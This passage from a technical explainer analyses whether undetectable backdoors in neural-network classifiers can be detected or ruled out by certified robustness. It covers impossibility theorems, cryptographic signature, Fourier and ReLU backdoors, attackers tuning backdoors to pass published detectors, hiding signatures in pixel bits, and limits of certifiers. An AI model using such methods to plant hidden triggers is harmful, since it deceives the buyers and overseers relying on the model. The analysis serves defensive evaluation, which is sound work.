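Even so, Pichler and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. If there are only K possible examples, a guarantee is possible only when the training set contains at least about √(βK ln(1/2α)) examples. More training data help because they contain more evidence of the poison. The table gives this minimum for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

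| Data | Minimum size of training set |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 10⁹⁴² |
| Adult census records | 10⁹ |
| Iris flower measurements | 10 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The limits apply even to a detector that sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly.

A second theorem shows that detection is possible when there are few enough possible examples. If only 100 different examples were possible and the attacker had poisoned a tenth of the data, the theorem would guarantee an error below 10% with about 3.8 million training examples. A third theorem connects the problem to recognising data from an unfamiliar source. If that task is learnable, a detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows both distributions.

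The impossibility result is less discouraging than the table suggests, because it rules out only a detector that works for all data and all attacks. Every detector fails on some combination of clean data and attack, but that data may look nothing like photographs or loan applications. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in particular settings, and conclude that a detector must rely on assumptions about the data or the attacker.

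The 2022 result is stronger in this respect, because an inspector who knows exactly how the Fourier backdoor works and which data the trainer used it on may still be unable to detect it without the key. Unlike the other result, however, the 2022 proofs apply only to computationally efficient inspectors.

### Cruder backdoors

Real attackers may not use lattices and signatures. They may just poison the training data, and tests catch many attacks of that kind. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that detection is easier than researchers had assumed, because a defender can find any change that activates the same weakness and does not have to recover the original trigger. Repair is harder, because these alternative triggers can still work after a defence has disabled the original one.

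Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 models contain a crude backdoor and 10 contain an undetectable one. An efficient test catches 90% of the crude backdoors and never flags a clean model. The 10 models with undetectable backdoors also pass, because no efficient test can tell them from clean models. Of the 9,910 models that pass, 10 have crude backdoors and 10 have undetectable ones, so the chance that a passing model has a backdoor is about 0.2%, down from 1.1% before the test. Even a test that caught every crude backdoor would still pass the 10 models with undetectable ones.

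Real detectors also flag clean models, and Pichler and colleagues found that almost all papers on defences do not report how often. If 1% of models had a backdoor, a detector that caught 90% of them and flagged 5% of clean models would correctly flag 90 of every 10,000 models and wrongly flag 495.

The calculation also depends on attackers not responding to the test. A trainer can run the published detectors before delivering a model and keep adjusting the backdoor until it passes. Pichler and colleagues argue that researchers should give the attacker this advantage when evaluating a detector. In a toy example, their detector checks whether the data look normal along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction replaces about half of 150 training examples, changing the classifier's decisions without triggering the detector.

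The cryptographic backdoors are also not especially difficult to build, as the Fourier implementation in ordinary Python showed. Their main practical limitation is the kind of network they need. A buyer can rule out the constructions with the strongest white-box proofs by insisting on an ordinary deep network with every layer trained and refusing obfuscated networks, but would still have no proof that the network is clean.

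Testing is therefore most useful when the trainer is honest but someone else may have tampered with the training data, or when the only attackers are strangers. If the bank suspects the trainer, a failed test is a good reason to reject the model, but a passed test is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor if the trainer can plant an undetectable one.

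## Does undetectability rule out certification?

A sound certificate covers every perturbation within the stated distance, including those made with a backdoor key, so a backdoor cannot cause a sound certifier to issue a false guarantee. The roadblock that Goldwasser and colleagues describe is instead about whether an efficient certifier can ever approve a model that is robust.

### The argument step by step

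The argument has two premises.

- Some training algorithm produces robust classifiers, with no adversarial examples within a distance r. The paper imagines an idealised algorithm whose classifiers have none at all.
- That algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, and its triggers change an input by at most r.

By definition, the backdoor ensures that every input to the model has an adversarial example within r. Because the backdoor is undetectable, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from a robust one. So no efficient algorithm can establish that a robust model is robust.

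Both premises must hold for the same training algorithm, at the same distance and against the same kind of inspector. The paper's two abstracts differ on this point. The abstract on its public listing says the construction can already produce a classifier that looks robust but has an adversarial example near every input. The abstract in the revised paper makes this result conditional on "constructing undetectable backdoor for an 'adversarially-robust' learning algorithm". Both call undetectable backdoors a significant theoretical roadblock.

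The conditional wording is more accurate because the paper shows how to plant the required undetectable backdoor with any training algorithm only when inspectors are limited to querying the model. When inspectors can read the weights, the paper shows this only for the Fourier and ReLU networks.

### What follows for a sound certifier

To derive the consequence for certifiers, suppose an efficient, sound certifier certifies a fraction *a* of test inputs at radius *r*, averaged over honest models. Suppose also that a backdoor lets an attacker flip the output on any input by changing that input by at most *r*, in the same distance measure.

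1. In a backdoored model, every input has a triggered version within r that gets a different output. A sound certifier therefore certifies none of them.
2. An inspector can turn the certifier into a detector by drawing one test input, running the certifier on it, and answering "honest" if it issues a certificate and "backdoored" if it doesn't.
3. The detector answers "honest" with probability a for an honest model and 0 for a backdoored one, so its advantage is a.
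4. If the backdoor is undetectable, every efficient detector's advantage is negligible, so a is negligible too.

Either the certifier certifies almost nothing on honest models at that radius, or the backdoor is detectable.

For example, if a = 0.6 and the inspector is equally likely to receive either kind of model, the detector is right about every backdoored model and 60% of honest ones, or 80% overall. If the certifier wrongly certifies an input to a backdoored model with probability 0.001, the advantage is still at least 0.599. The detector is much more accurate with ten inputs. If the certifier covers 60% of inputs on each honest model, the chance that it certifies none of the ten is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. The chance that it wrongly certifies at least one of ten inputs to a backdoored model is at most 1%.

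The certifier doesn't need to find a trigger to do this. It issues a certificate only when it can rule out every harmful change, which it can't do if one exists. The bank is therefore safe from false certificates in either case. The roadblock would hurt honest trainers, who could build a robust model but have no way to get it certified.

Three details limit the derivation. First, the formal definition requires a backdoor to work only on a specified set of inputs, and the trainer may choose a small set. If the backdoor works on a share s of test inputs, a sound certifier may still certify up to 1 − s of them, so the detector's advantage is at least a − (1 − s). With a = 0.6, this lower bound is 0.5 when s = 0.9. It falls to zero when s = 0.4, because the trainer could have placed the backdoor on the 40% of inputs that the certifier would have declined anyway. If 60% of inputs are certified,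 the bank therefore knows that those inputs are protected but learns nothing about the others.

The certificate's distance measure must also match the backdoor's. In the earlier example with small pictures, the signature changed up to 513 brightness values by 1/255 each. A certificate against all changes of up to 8/255 per value would exclude that backdoor. A certificate against arbitrary changes to any ten values would not, and neither would one against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.05. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that certified robustness protects against backdoors that act like small adversarial changes, but not against attacks in a different measure or triggers that are not small changes, such as a physical object in the scene.

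Some backdoors, such as the ReLU one, allow inspectors a small but non-negligible advantage. If no efficient inspector can have an advantage above 0.02, the same reasoning limits *a* to 0.02.

### Certifiers that only query the model

The roadblock to certification applies to any certifier that can only submit inputs and read outputs, whatever the training algorithm, and it does not depend on cryptography. Suppose an honest algorithm always returns the same classifier, which approves every application. No classifier could be more robust, but a certifier that has seen a million queries approved still has not ruled out a hidden rule that denies some application it did not try.

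For the checksum backdoor with a secret of n = 100 bits, q queries have at most a q/2¹⁰⁰ chance of hitting a triggered input. Until that happens, the certifier gets the same answers from the backdoored model as from the honest one, so it must treat them alike. Since it must not certify the backdoored model, the share of inputs it certifies on the honest one is at most q/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ for a million queries. This limit applies at any radius that allows 101 coordinates to change sign, even if the certifier has unlimited computing time between queries.

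Query-only certification can still work at very small distances, where the certifier can test every possible change. If an application consists of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, only 500,501 versions differ from it in at most two answers, including the original, and a certifier could submit them all. A backdoor needs changes large enough to hide a long secret, and there are far too many possible changes of that size to test.

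This limit applies to the model as delivered. A buyer who averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input creates a new classifier, and certifying that classifier is a separate problem.

### Certifiers that read the weights

Black-box undetectability does not limit a certifier that reads the weights. If a network has a signature checker attached, a sound certifier cannot certify it as robust at a radius that includes the triggered input, whether or not anyone notices the checker.

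Goldwasser and colleagues discuss training methods that come with a provable upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause, and claim more broadly that "our constructions can subvert these defenses". This is true if the buyer accepts the trainer's word for the bound. But if the buyer recalculates the bound from the delivered weights, and the model has a signature backdoor within the bound's radius, the calculation will not give the promised guarantee.

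White-box undetectability would prevent a certifier that reads the weights from working, so a certifier that does work is evidence against it. Suppose a training algorithm regularly produces networks on which some efficient, sound certifier certifies 60% of inputs at radius r. Then that algorithm has no white-box undetectable backdoor that works on every input within r. This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds under any cryptographic assumption. Certified training that succeeds at a given radius therefore disproves the second premise for the networks it produces, at that radius.

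Both premises can hold if honest trainers obfuscate their networks. A trainer could use a robust training algorithm and then obfuscate the resulting network, which changes neither its outputs nor its robustness. The backdoor that Kalavasis and colleagues built would then be white-box undetectable. So no efficient certifier could certify more than a negligible share of inputs to the honest obfuscated network, even though every input might be safe.

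This is a complete example of the roadblock, but a buyer can avoid it by refusing obfuscated networks. An honest trainer who obfuscates a robust model to protect trade secrets would also give up the chance to have it certified.

### Certifiers that check a proof from the trainer

The trainer knows more about a model than its weights reveal, including which random numbers it drew. It may also have used months of computing time to look for a proof of robustness. Suppose it found one and sends it to the bank with the model, so that the bank only has to check the proof.

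Indistinguishability of the models does not rule out this arrangement, because the bank receives a proof along with the model, while the inspector in the definition receives only a model. Similarly, nobody knows an efficient way to tell a product of two very large primes from a product of three. But the person who made the number can list its factors, and anyone can then multiply them together and check that each is prime. Without the list, the numbers remain as hard to tell apart as before.

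In the same way, an honest trainer could prove that an input has no adversarial example within r, while the trainer of a backdoored model could not, because the statement would be false. The earlier derivation fails at its second step because an inspector who has only the model has no proof to give the checker. If anyone could efficiently compute the proof from the weights, the checker would become an ordinary certifier that reads the weights, and the derivation would apply again.

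Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a hint from the trainer can let a checker distinguish models that are otherwise almost impossible to tell apart. For one of their backdoored networks, the hint is the key z, which the trainer can reveal. The checker runs the network on an all-zeros input and on z, and accepts if the two outputs are extremely close. An outsider has only a negligible chance of efficiently producing a hint that passes. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using this test to prove who trained a model, and note that a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker without revealing the key, would make the test reusable.

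That example proves that a backdoor is present, but the bank wants proof that none is. This is harder because a proof of robustness has to cover every possible change to the input, while a single adversarial example shows that a model is fragile. For common types of network, complexity theorists expect that some robust models have no short proof of robustness. The trainer can avoid those models by choosing to train one that has a short proof.

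If the honest training algorithm delivers a proof of robustness along with the model, an undetectable backdoor would need to come with a convincing proof of robustness for a model that isn't robust. A proof that the trainer followed the agreed training procedure is a different kind of guarantee, and it implies robustness only if following the procedure guarantees a robust model.

### Exact verifiers that take too long

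Some programs, called exact verifiers, settle the question by checking every case. A ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 60 of them has at most 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, on-off combinations to consider. A verifier can often discard many combinations at once and finish quickly on a small network, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

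Such a verifier could certify 60% of inputs on honest networks and reject every backdoored network without contradicting any of the proofs. Undetectability rules out only detectors that run in polynomial time. It also describes what happens as networks grow, and does not identify the size at which exact verification becomes impractical. If the network is small enough, the bank may be able to wait for exact verification to finish.

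Even an exact verifier that finished instantly would not help detect the Fourier backdoor, because it would find adversarial examples at the key's distance in both backdoored and honest networks.

### Honest Fourier networks are fragile

The Fourier backdoor is the natural candidate for the second premise because it has the best proof of white-box undetectability. But the first premise fails at the distance the backdoor's key requires.

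Each neuron in any trained Fourier network computes the cosine of an angle. Adding a change of length r to an input in a random direction shifts that angle by 2π times the inner product of the change and the neuron's weights. With many input coordinates, this shift is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 2πr. Averaging the cosine over these shifts multiplies the feature's original value by exp(−2π²r²), which is also the correlation between the original and new features.

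| Length of the change, r | Correlation between old and new features |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ |

The key has length 2d^(1/2c), which is more than 2 for any choice of c. At that distance, the network's output effectively no longer depends on the original input.

The effect on the score is just as large. With 10,000 neurons and output weights of total length 1, no ordinary input scores much more than √(10,000/2), or about 71. A random change of length 1 reduces that score, on average, to at most 71 × 3 × 10⁻⁹, or about 0.0000002. The rest of the new score is effectively noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the score is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Someone without a key who tries ten random directions will flip the output at least once about 99.9% of the time. Training the output weights differently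 does not help, because the attacker picks the direction afterwards. Shrinking the inputs before they enter the network does not help either, because the key then becomes longer by the same factor in the original units.

In an experiment by Collins and colleagues, a random fake key changed about half of the predictions, which fits this calculation. It is not a clean test, because they used a backdoored network and did not state the fake key's length. They also report that two honest networks with independently drawn features made unrelated decisions on individual inputs, which suggests that much of what these networks decided depended on the random draw.

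Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples against the Fourier construction than the key provides. The calculation above is one way to see why. The shortest possible key is more than twice as long as a random change of length 1, and with 10,000 input coordinates and c = 4, the key is more than six times as long. The key still has one practical advantage, because its holder can flip an output without querying the model or seeing its weights. An outsider has to check which changes work, and a loan applicant may get only one attempt.

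This also weakens a contrast that Goldwasser and colleagues draw between backdoors and natural adversarial examples. They argue that a backdoor needs a change of only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number, while natural adversarial examples need about √d. But the geometric results they cite give only an upper limit: most inputs lie within roughly √d of an error. Particular classifiers can be much more fragile. In a Fourier network, a change of length 1 is enough however large d is.

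### What a certifiably robust output layer protects

The Fourier backdoor works even if the output layer is a certifiably robust linear classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial attacks. These two points could give the impression that they have planted an undetectable backdoor in a certifiably robust model.

However, the output layer operates on the features rather than the input, so its certificate covers only changes to the features. If the output weights have length 1 and the score is 50, no change to the feature vector shorter than 50 can alter the decision. The Fourier key flips the sign of every feature, which moves a feature vector of length 71 by about 141. This is far more than 50, so the backdoor still works even though the certificate is correct.

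To protect inputs, the buyer needs to know how far a change in the input can move the features. For a network with 10,000 neurons and 100 input coordinates, the cosine layer can stretch a small change by a factor of up to about 2π × (100 + 10), or 691. Even the largest possible score, about 71, guarantees an input only against changes of length 71/691, or about 0.10, and the shortest possible key is nearly 20 times as long.

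A certificate at radius 0.10 does not conflict with a backdoor that needs a perturbation of 2 or more. Undetectability implies that an efficient certifier must certify about the same share of inputs at 0.10 on backdoored Fourier networks as on honest ones, and all of those certificates would be true. Any noticeable difference in that share would reveal the backdoor.

The margin assumption in the 2022 proof does not make the honest network robust either. It requires every valid input's score to be at least a certain distance from zero, but it does not constrain the scores of nearby inputs.

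### Whether any construction meets both premises

The ReLU backdoor has the same problem as the Fourier one. An honest network of this type outputs an average of about 0.40 times the length of its input, and all valid inputs have length 1. In the earlier example with θ = 0.05, the trigger had to be at least 20 times as long as the input. Adding almost any vector of that length to an input raises the average to about 8, so an outsider can turn a "no" into a "yes" without a key.

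The table compares the constructions that can flip a classifier's output and have at least a partial proof.

| Backdoor | Are honest models robust at the trigger's distance? | Is the backdoor hidden from someone who reads the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes, if the training algorithm makes them robust | No proof |
| Signature in an obfuscated network | Yes, if the training algorithm makes them robust | Yes, if honest trainers also obfuscate |
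| Fourier | No | Yes |
| ReLU | No | Yes, apart from a slight advantage |
| Signal hidden under noise in a deep network | Not established, since the tests used ordinary networks | In theory for weak signals, but not at the strengths tested |

Only the obfuscated construction meets both premises against a certifier that reads the network's weights. The table omits the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues plant in deep networks because that backdoor does not flip outputs.

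### How far the argument reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues write that their reasoning applies to "any conceivable robust learning algorithm that may be developed in the future". They are right about certifiers that only query the model, provided a trigger can be added to the input without moving it beyond the certified distance. At such distances, no advance in training can make a delivered model certifiable by queries alone.

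For certifiers that read the weights, the claim is also correct if it means that the argument covers any future algorithm for which a suitable backdoor exists. The derivation shows that such an algorithm must produce networks that are robust at some distance but whose robustness no efficient certifier can prove from the weights. These networks may be common. A network can withstand every known attack at 8/255 while available certifiers fail to certify most of its inputs, and nobody currently knows whether better certifiers would succeed or the task is infeasible.

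Nobody has planted a provably undetectable backdoor in an unobfuscated network of that kind or shown that it is impossible. Eggen and colleagues note that the 2022 work left open whether white-box undetectability is achievable for general models. The fragility of Fourier networks comes from their cosine features, and a different construction might not share it. Choudhary and colleagues identify an obstacle in the 2022 proofs, which need honest weights to follow a known random distribution. If someone overcame that obstacle for a robust training algorithm, better certifiers would no longer help a buyer who had only the weights, unless they were powerful enough to break the underlying cryptography. The buyer would otherwise need a proof from the trainer.

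## Certified training and certificates computed from the weights

A buyer who has a network's weights can calculate robustness certificates without the trainer's help. The fastest methods need little more computation than running the network, while the most exact can take many minutes per input. How many inputs these methods certify depends heavily on whether the trainer designed the network for certification.

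### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation runs a network on a whole range of inputs at once. For each neuron, it uses the lowest and highest values the previous layer could produce to compute the lowest and highest values the neuron could produce.

For example, suppose a network has one input, two ReLU neurons and the output

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.2,

and a positive output means "approve". At x = 0.5 both neurons produce 0.5, so the output is 0.2 and the network approves. The table shows the bounds for two sizes of change.

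| | Changes up to 0.05 | Changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | [0.45, 0.55] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| First neuron | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| Second neuron | [0.45, 0.55] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| Output | [0.05, 0.35] | [−0.1, 0.5] |

The lower bound on the output combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second neuron's highest. For changes up to 0.05, the bound is 0.4 − 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.05, which is positive, so the method certifies the approval. For changes up to 0.1, the bound is −0.1, so the method does not certify the approval.

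The approval is in fact safe against changes up to 0.1. Both neurons are on throughout that range, so the output is x − 0.3, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The interval method combined the first neuron's value at x = 0.4 with the second neuron's value at x = 0.6, and no single input can produce both. Such mistakes only widen the bounds, so the method is sound. But it certifies this approval only for changes below about 0.067, even though the approval holds for any change smaller than 0.2.

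### Tighter bounds and exact search

A linear relaxation avoids some of this error by expressing each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input, so that terms can cancel. In the example, it derives x − 0.3 and finds the exact range. A neuron that might be on or off still needs an approximation, because the graph of ReLU bends at zero. The method encloses the bend between straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat loose.

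Branch and bound removes the slack by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Suppose the last number in the formula were 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the buyer wanted a certificate for every x from 0 to 0.6. Interval bounds put the output between −0.3 and 1, which is too wide a range to tell whether a certificate can be issued. The first neuron switches on at x = 0.25, so the verifier splits the range there.

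- From 0 to 0.25 the first neuron is off. The output is 0.3 − x, which is at least 0.05.
- From 0.25 to 0.6 it is on. The output is x − 0.2, which is also at least 0.05.

Both cases are positive, so the whole range is safe. In this small example, a well-chosen straight line would have proved the range safe without a split. Modern verifiers combine the two techniques.

Because exact search can take so long, verifiers run under a time limit and return no answer if it runs out. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, allowed 1,000 seconds per picture. For CIFAR-10 networks trained by two leading methods, with changes up to 2/255 per value, verification took 1,311 and 1,585 hours in total. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 and 227 hours, and the same networks came out best.

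### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is at most L and the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin m, then no change to the input of Euclidean length below m/(√2 · L) can alter the decision. The √2 appears because moving the list of scores by a distance of 1 can lower the highest by about 0.71 and raise the runner-up by the same amount, which narrows the margin by √2.

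For example, if L = 1 and a picture scores 0.9 for "ship" and 0.5 for "truck", the certified radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. Once the buyer knows L, each certificate takes a single run of the network.

Finding a small enough L is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid upper bound on L. In the two-neuron example the layers have constants √5 and √2, so L is at most about 3.16. With a single score, the radius is the score divided by L, or 0.2/3.16 ≈ 0.063, close to the interval method's 0.067.

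In ordinary deep networks the product is usually far too high to be useful, and a large margin does not make up for a large Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24.

Designers get a Lipschitz constant of 1 by building the network from layers that never increase distances. They often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Some training methods only penalise departures from orthogonality, so the trained matrices may be slightly non-orthogonal. Others compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix.

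The buyer does not have to trust either method, because anyone with the weights can calculate an upper limit on how much each matrix stretches distances. If 100 matrices each stretched distances by 0.1%, together they could stretch them by about 10.5%, and the certified radii would be about a tenth smaller than the trainer promised.

### Training a network to be certifiable

The goal of robust training is to reduce the worst loss that any allowed change to an input can cause. Calculating that loss exactly is impractical for large networks, so training methods approximate it. Adversarial training uses the loss on an adversarial example found by an attack such as PGD, but this loss may be lower than the true worst case. Certified training uses an upper bound, such as the loss for the worst outputs that the interval bounds allow.

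The two-neuron network shows how this changes what a network learns. A common loss for an input that should be approved is ln(1 + e^(−output)). For input changes of up to 0.1, the true worst output is 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.644. The interval bound of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.744, and certified training adjusts the weights to reduce this higher loss.

It can do so without changing any output in the range. The simpler network ReLU(x) − 0.3 has the same output for every x above 0.25, but its interval bounds for changes up to 0.1 are exactly 0.1 and 0.3. Certified training favours networks like this one, which do not rely on large values cancelling out.

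*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* shows how much difference this makes in practice. It adversarially trains a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, then trains a second network of the same design with AD-CERT, a certified training method that combines interval bounds with imitation of the first network.

| Largest change per value | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
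|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

"About 0%" is a rough figure, meaning that the verifier certified none of the first ten test pictures within 1,000 seconds each.

The adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 could therefore be almost anything up to 72%. The AD-CERT network's must lie between 65.08% and 68.39%, regardless of the attacker. Training for this guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy by 9.5 percentage points at 2/255 and almost 20 at 8/255.

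Interval bounds work best as training targets, even though they are among the loosest. One explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss change abruptly as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

The leading methods now combine interval bounds with attacks. One of them, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example, so its training loss is not a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because the verifier checks the full range of allowed input changes after training.

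### Why it does not matter who trained the network

The soundness proofs for interval bounds, linear relaxations and Lipschitz constants hold for any weights, however they were set. The bounds therefore also cover triggered inputs within the allowed range.

The bank itself needs to run a trusted certifier on the weights it will use, because a dishonest trainer could report a false certified accuracy, supply a rigged certifier or deliver different weights from the ones it certified.

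The bank can also certify each loan application as it arrives, which takes little computation if the network has a known Lipschitz constant. An applicant may have altered the application before the bank received it, but if the bank certifies the received version at radius r, any original within r of it would have got the same decision. An applicant who used a backdoor with a trigger no longer than r would get no certificate at that radius, because the original is within r and gets the opposite decision. The bank could send uncertified applications to a human reviewer.

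### The hidden signature

The earlier example with small pictures hides a 512-bit signature and a target bit in the last binary digit of each of 513 brightness values. To read one of these digits, the backdoored network needs a component whose output changes between 0 and 1 whenever the stored value changes by 1. A change of 1 in the stored value is a change of 1/255 on the classifier's scale, so the component must multiply some small changes by at least 255.

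Suppose a buyer applies interval bounds for changes up to 1/255 per value. A stored value of 100 might then be 99, 100 or 101, so its last bit could be 0 or 1. The same is true of every reserved bit, so the bounds must allow for every possible 512-bit string, including the valid signature. They must then allow for both final outputs, so the certifier declines to certify the input.

This failure to certify does not prove a backdoor exists, because a harmless component that read the last digits could also make the bounds too wide.

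To prove that the picture is not robust, a branch-and-bound verifier would have to produce a triggered version of it, which would mean forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, the verifier will run out of time and abstain.

At much smaller radii, a certificate may be possible but useless. For example, the digit-reading component's output could stay the same for changes up to 0.4/255, and a certifier might correctly certify the picture at that radius. But stored pictures can change only in whole steps of 1/255, so the certificate would not rule out any real alteration.

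A Euclidean certificate must have a radius of at least 0.089 to exclude this backdoor. Researchers often use 36/255, or about 0.141, which is enough here but not for a backdoor that uses a Dilithium2 signature, whose 19,360 bits could change a larger photograph by a Euclidean length of up to about 0.55. A certificate for changes of up to 1/255 per value excludes both backdoors, because a longer signature changes more values, but none by more than 1/255.

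### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Published comparisons of certified training methods should be read with some care. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained many methods under equal conditions and found that the claimed advantage of newer ones shrank considerably once older ones were tuned as carefully. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, using 300 training runs per method for each test.

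*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest results for Euclidean distance. Its networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and up to two billion weights, far more than earlier networks of this kind. In the table, Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 categories.

| Pictures | Changes covered | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
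|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 2/255 per value | Best in *CTBENCH* | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 2/255 per value | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 8/255 per value | Best in *CTBENCH* | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 8/255 per value | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 8/255 per value | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Up to 1/255 per value | Best in *CTBENCH* | 35.97% | 27.73% |
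| Tiny ImageNet | Up to 1/255 per value | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length up to 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length up to 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length up to 1 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Progress at 8/255 has almost stopped for standard ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues found that the original interval method, when well tuned, certifies 35.35% of images, within half a percentage point of AD-CERT. SortNet does better, but it uses a specialised design with a Lipschitz constant of 1. One of the stronger uncertified networks scores 75.28% under attack at the same limit, far above all of these figures.

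Scale has improved results on ImageNet. The earlier Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues use for comparison at radius 1 had an ordinary accuracy of 18.8% and certified 14.2%. But certified networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. The ordinary ImageNet network in the signature experiment by Ngo and colleagues was 80.11% accurate, 23 points more than the network certified at radius 36/255 and 39 points more than the one certified at radius 1.

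The CIFAR-10 network certified at 36/255, by contrast, is about as accurate, at 92.7%, as the ordinary network in the same experiment, although it has 512 million weights and its training included artificially generated pictures. Its certificate also covers only a very short distance, about 0.141. Shifting every brightness value in a CIFAR-10 picture by a single step of 1/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 0.217, which is outside the certificate. In an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, with 150,528 values, the same barely visible shift has a length of about 1.52, which is outside even the certificate at radius 1.

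Buyers will probably get somewhat lower results on their own data. Researchers commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images, which inflates the final score. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method they tested.

### What the certificates leave out

A certificate covers only a specified set of input changes, and certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. The CIFAR-10 network with 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 has 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). The Fourier backdoor's key has a length of more than 2, well beyond any radius in the table.

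A certificate for one distance measure also guarantees little under another. A certificate for changes of up to 2/255 per value covers every change of Euclidean length up to 2/255, or about 0.008, but not every longer one. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a Euclidean certificate at 36/255 covers shifting every value at once only if the shift is at most about 0.65/255, which is less than the 1/255 step between adjacent pixel values.

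Some backdoors are triggered by a feature that some ordinary inputs already have, so no one has to alter the input. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* calls these semantic backdoors. One of its examples is a model that classifies every film review containing a certain name as positive. In the bank's case, the trainer might teach the classifier to approve anyone with a particular employer. A certifier could correctly certify such an approval, since the small changes it considers do not alter the employer.

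A trainer can still confine a backdoor to inputs that the certifier would decline to certify. At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, more than half of all images would be available for the backdoor. Certificates against small input changes also do not rule out the invariance-based backdoors described earlier, which make the output change too little.

These methods mostly cannot certify large language models. Such models rely on attention, which multiplies parts of the input by one another, and these products have no fixed Lipschitz constant. For example, raising x by 0.1 increases x² by about 2 when x is 10, but by about 200 when x is 1,000.

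Researchers have designed forms of attention with a known constant. However, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind these models, that has certificates at radii comparable to those of image networks.

For text, a certificate also needs a different measure of distance. Brau and colleagues describe a recent method for text classifiers that counts edits, such as insertions, deletions and substitutions. If a backdoor hid a 128-bit seed in deliberate typos, with each bit deciding whether a particular typo appears, it would need about 64 typos on average, which is more than a certificate for a few edits would cover.

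### Rounding and software faults

The certificates so far treat a network's weights and outputs as exact numbers, but computers round after most operations, so even the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Differences this small will seldom change the decision of an honestly trained network, but a malicious trainer can choose weights so that they do.

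The certifier itself may be faulty. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes a serious fault in a published certifier based on Lipschitz constants. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58 for a handwritten-digit classifier that had not been trained for robustness. The paper presents adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 pictures that the certifier had declared robust, out of 10,000 in the test set.

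The cause was a programming error that made the Lipschitz constant much too small. Since the certified radius is the margin divided by this constant, halving the constant doubles the radius. The paper's remedy is a new certifier that calculates with exact fractions, together with a computer-checked proof that its code meets the definition of robustness.

Brau and colleagues identify a related design fault in several certifiers. To estimate how far a matrix can stretch distances, these certifiers use a method that approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant. Methods that approach from above don't have this problem. Brau and colleagues also note that Hu and colleagues train their networks in low-precision arithmetic, so the claimed constant of 1 depends on rounding throughout the process. A buyer of such a network should recalculate the constant from the delivered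 weights.

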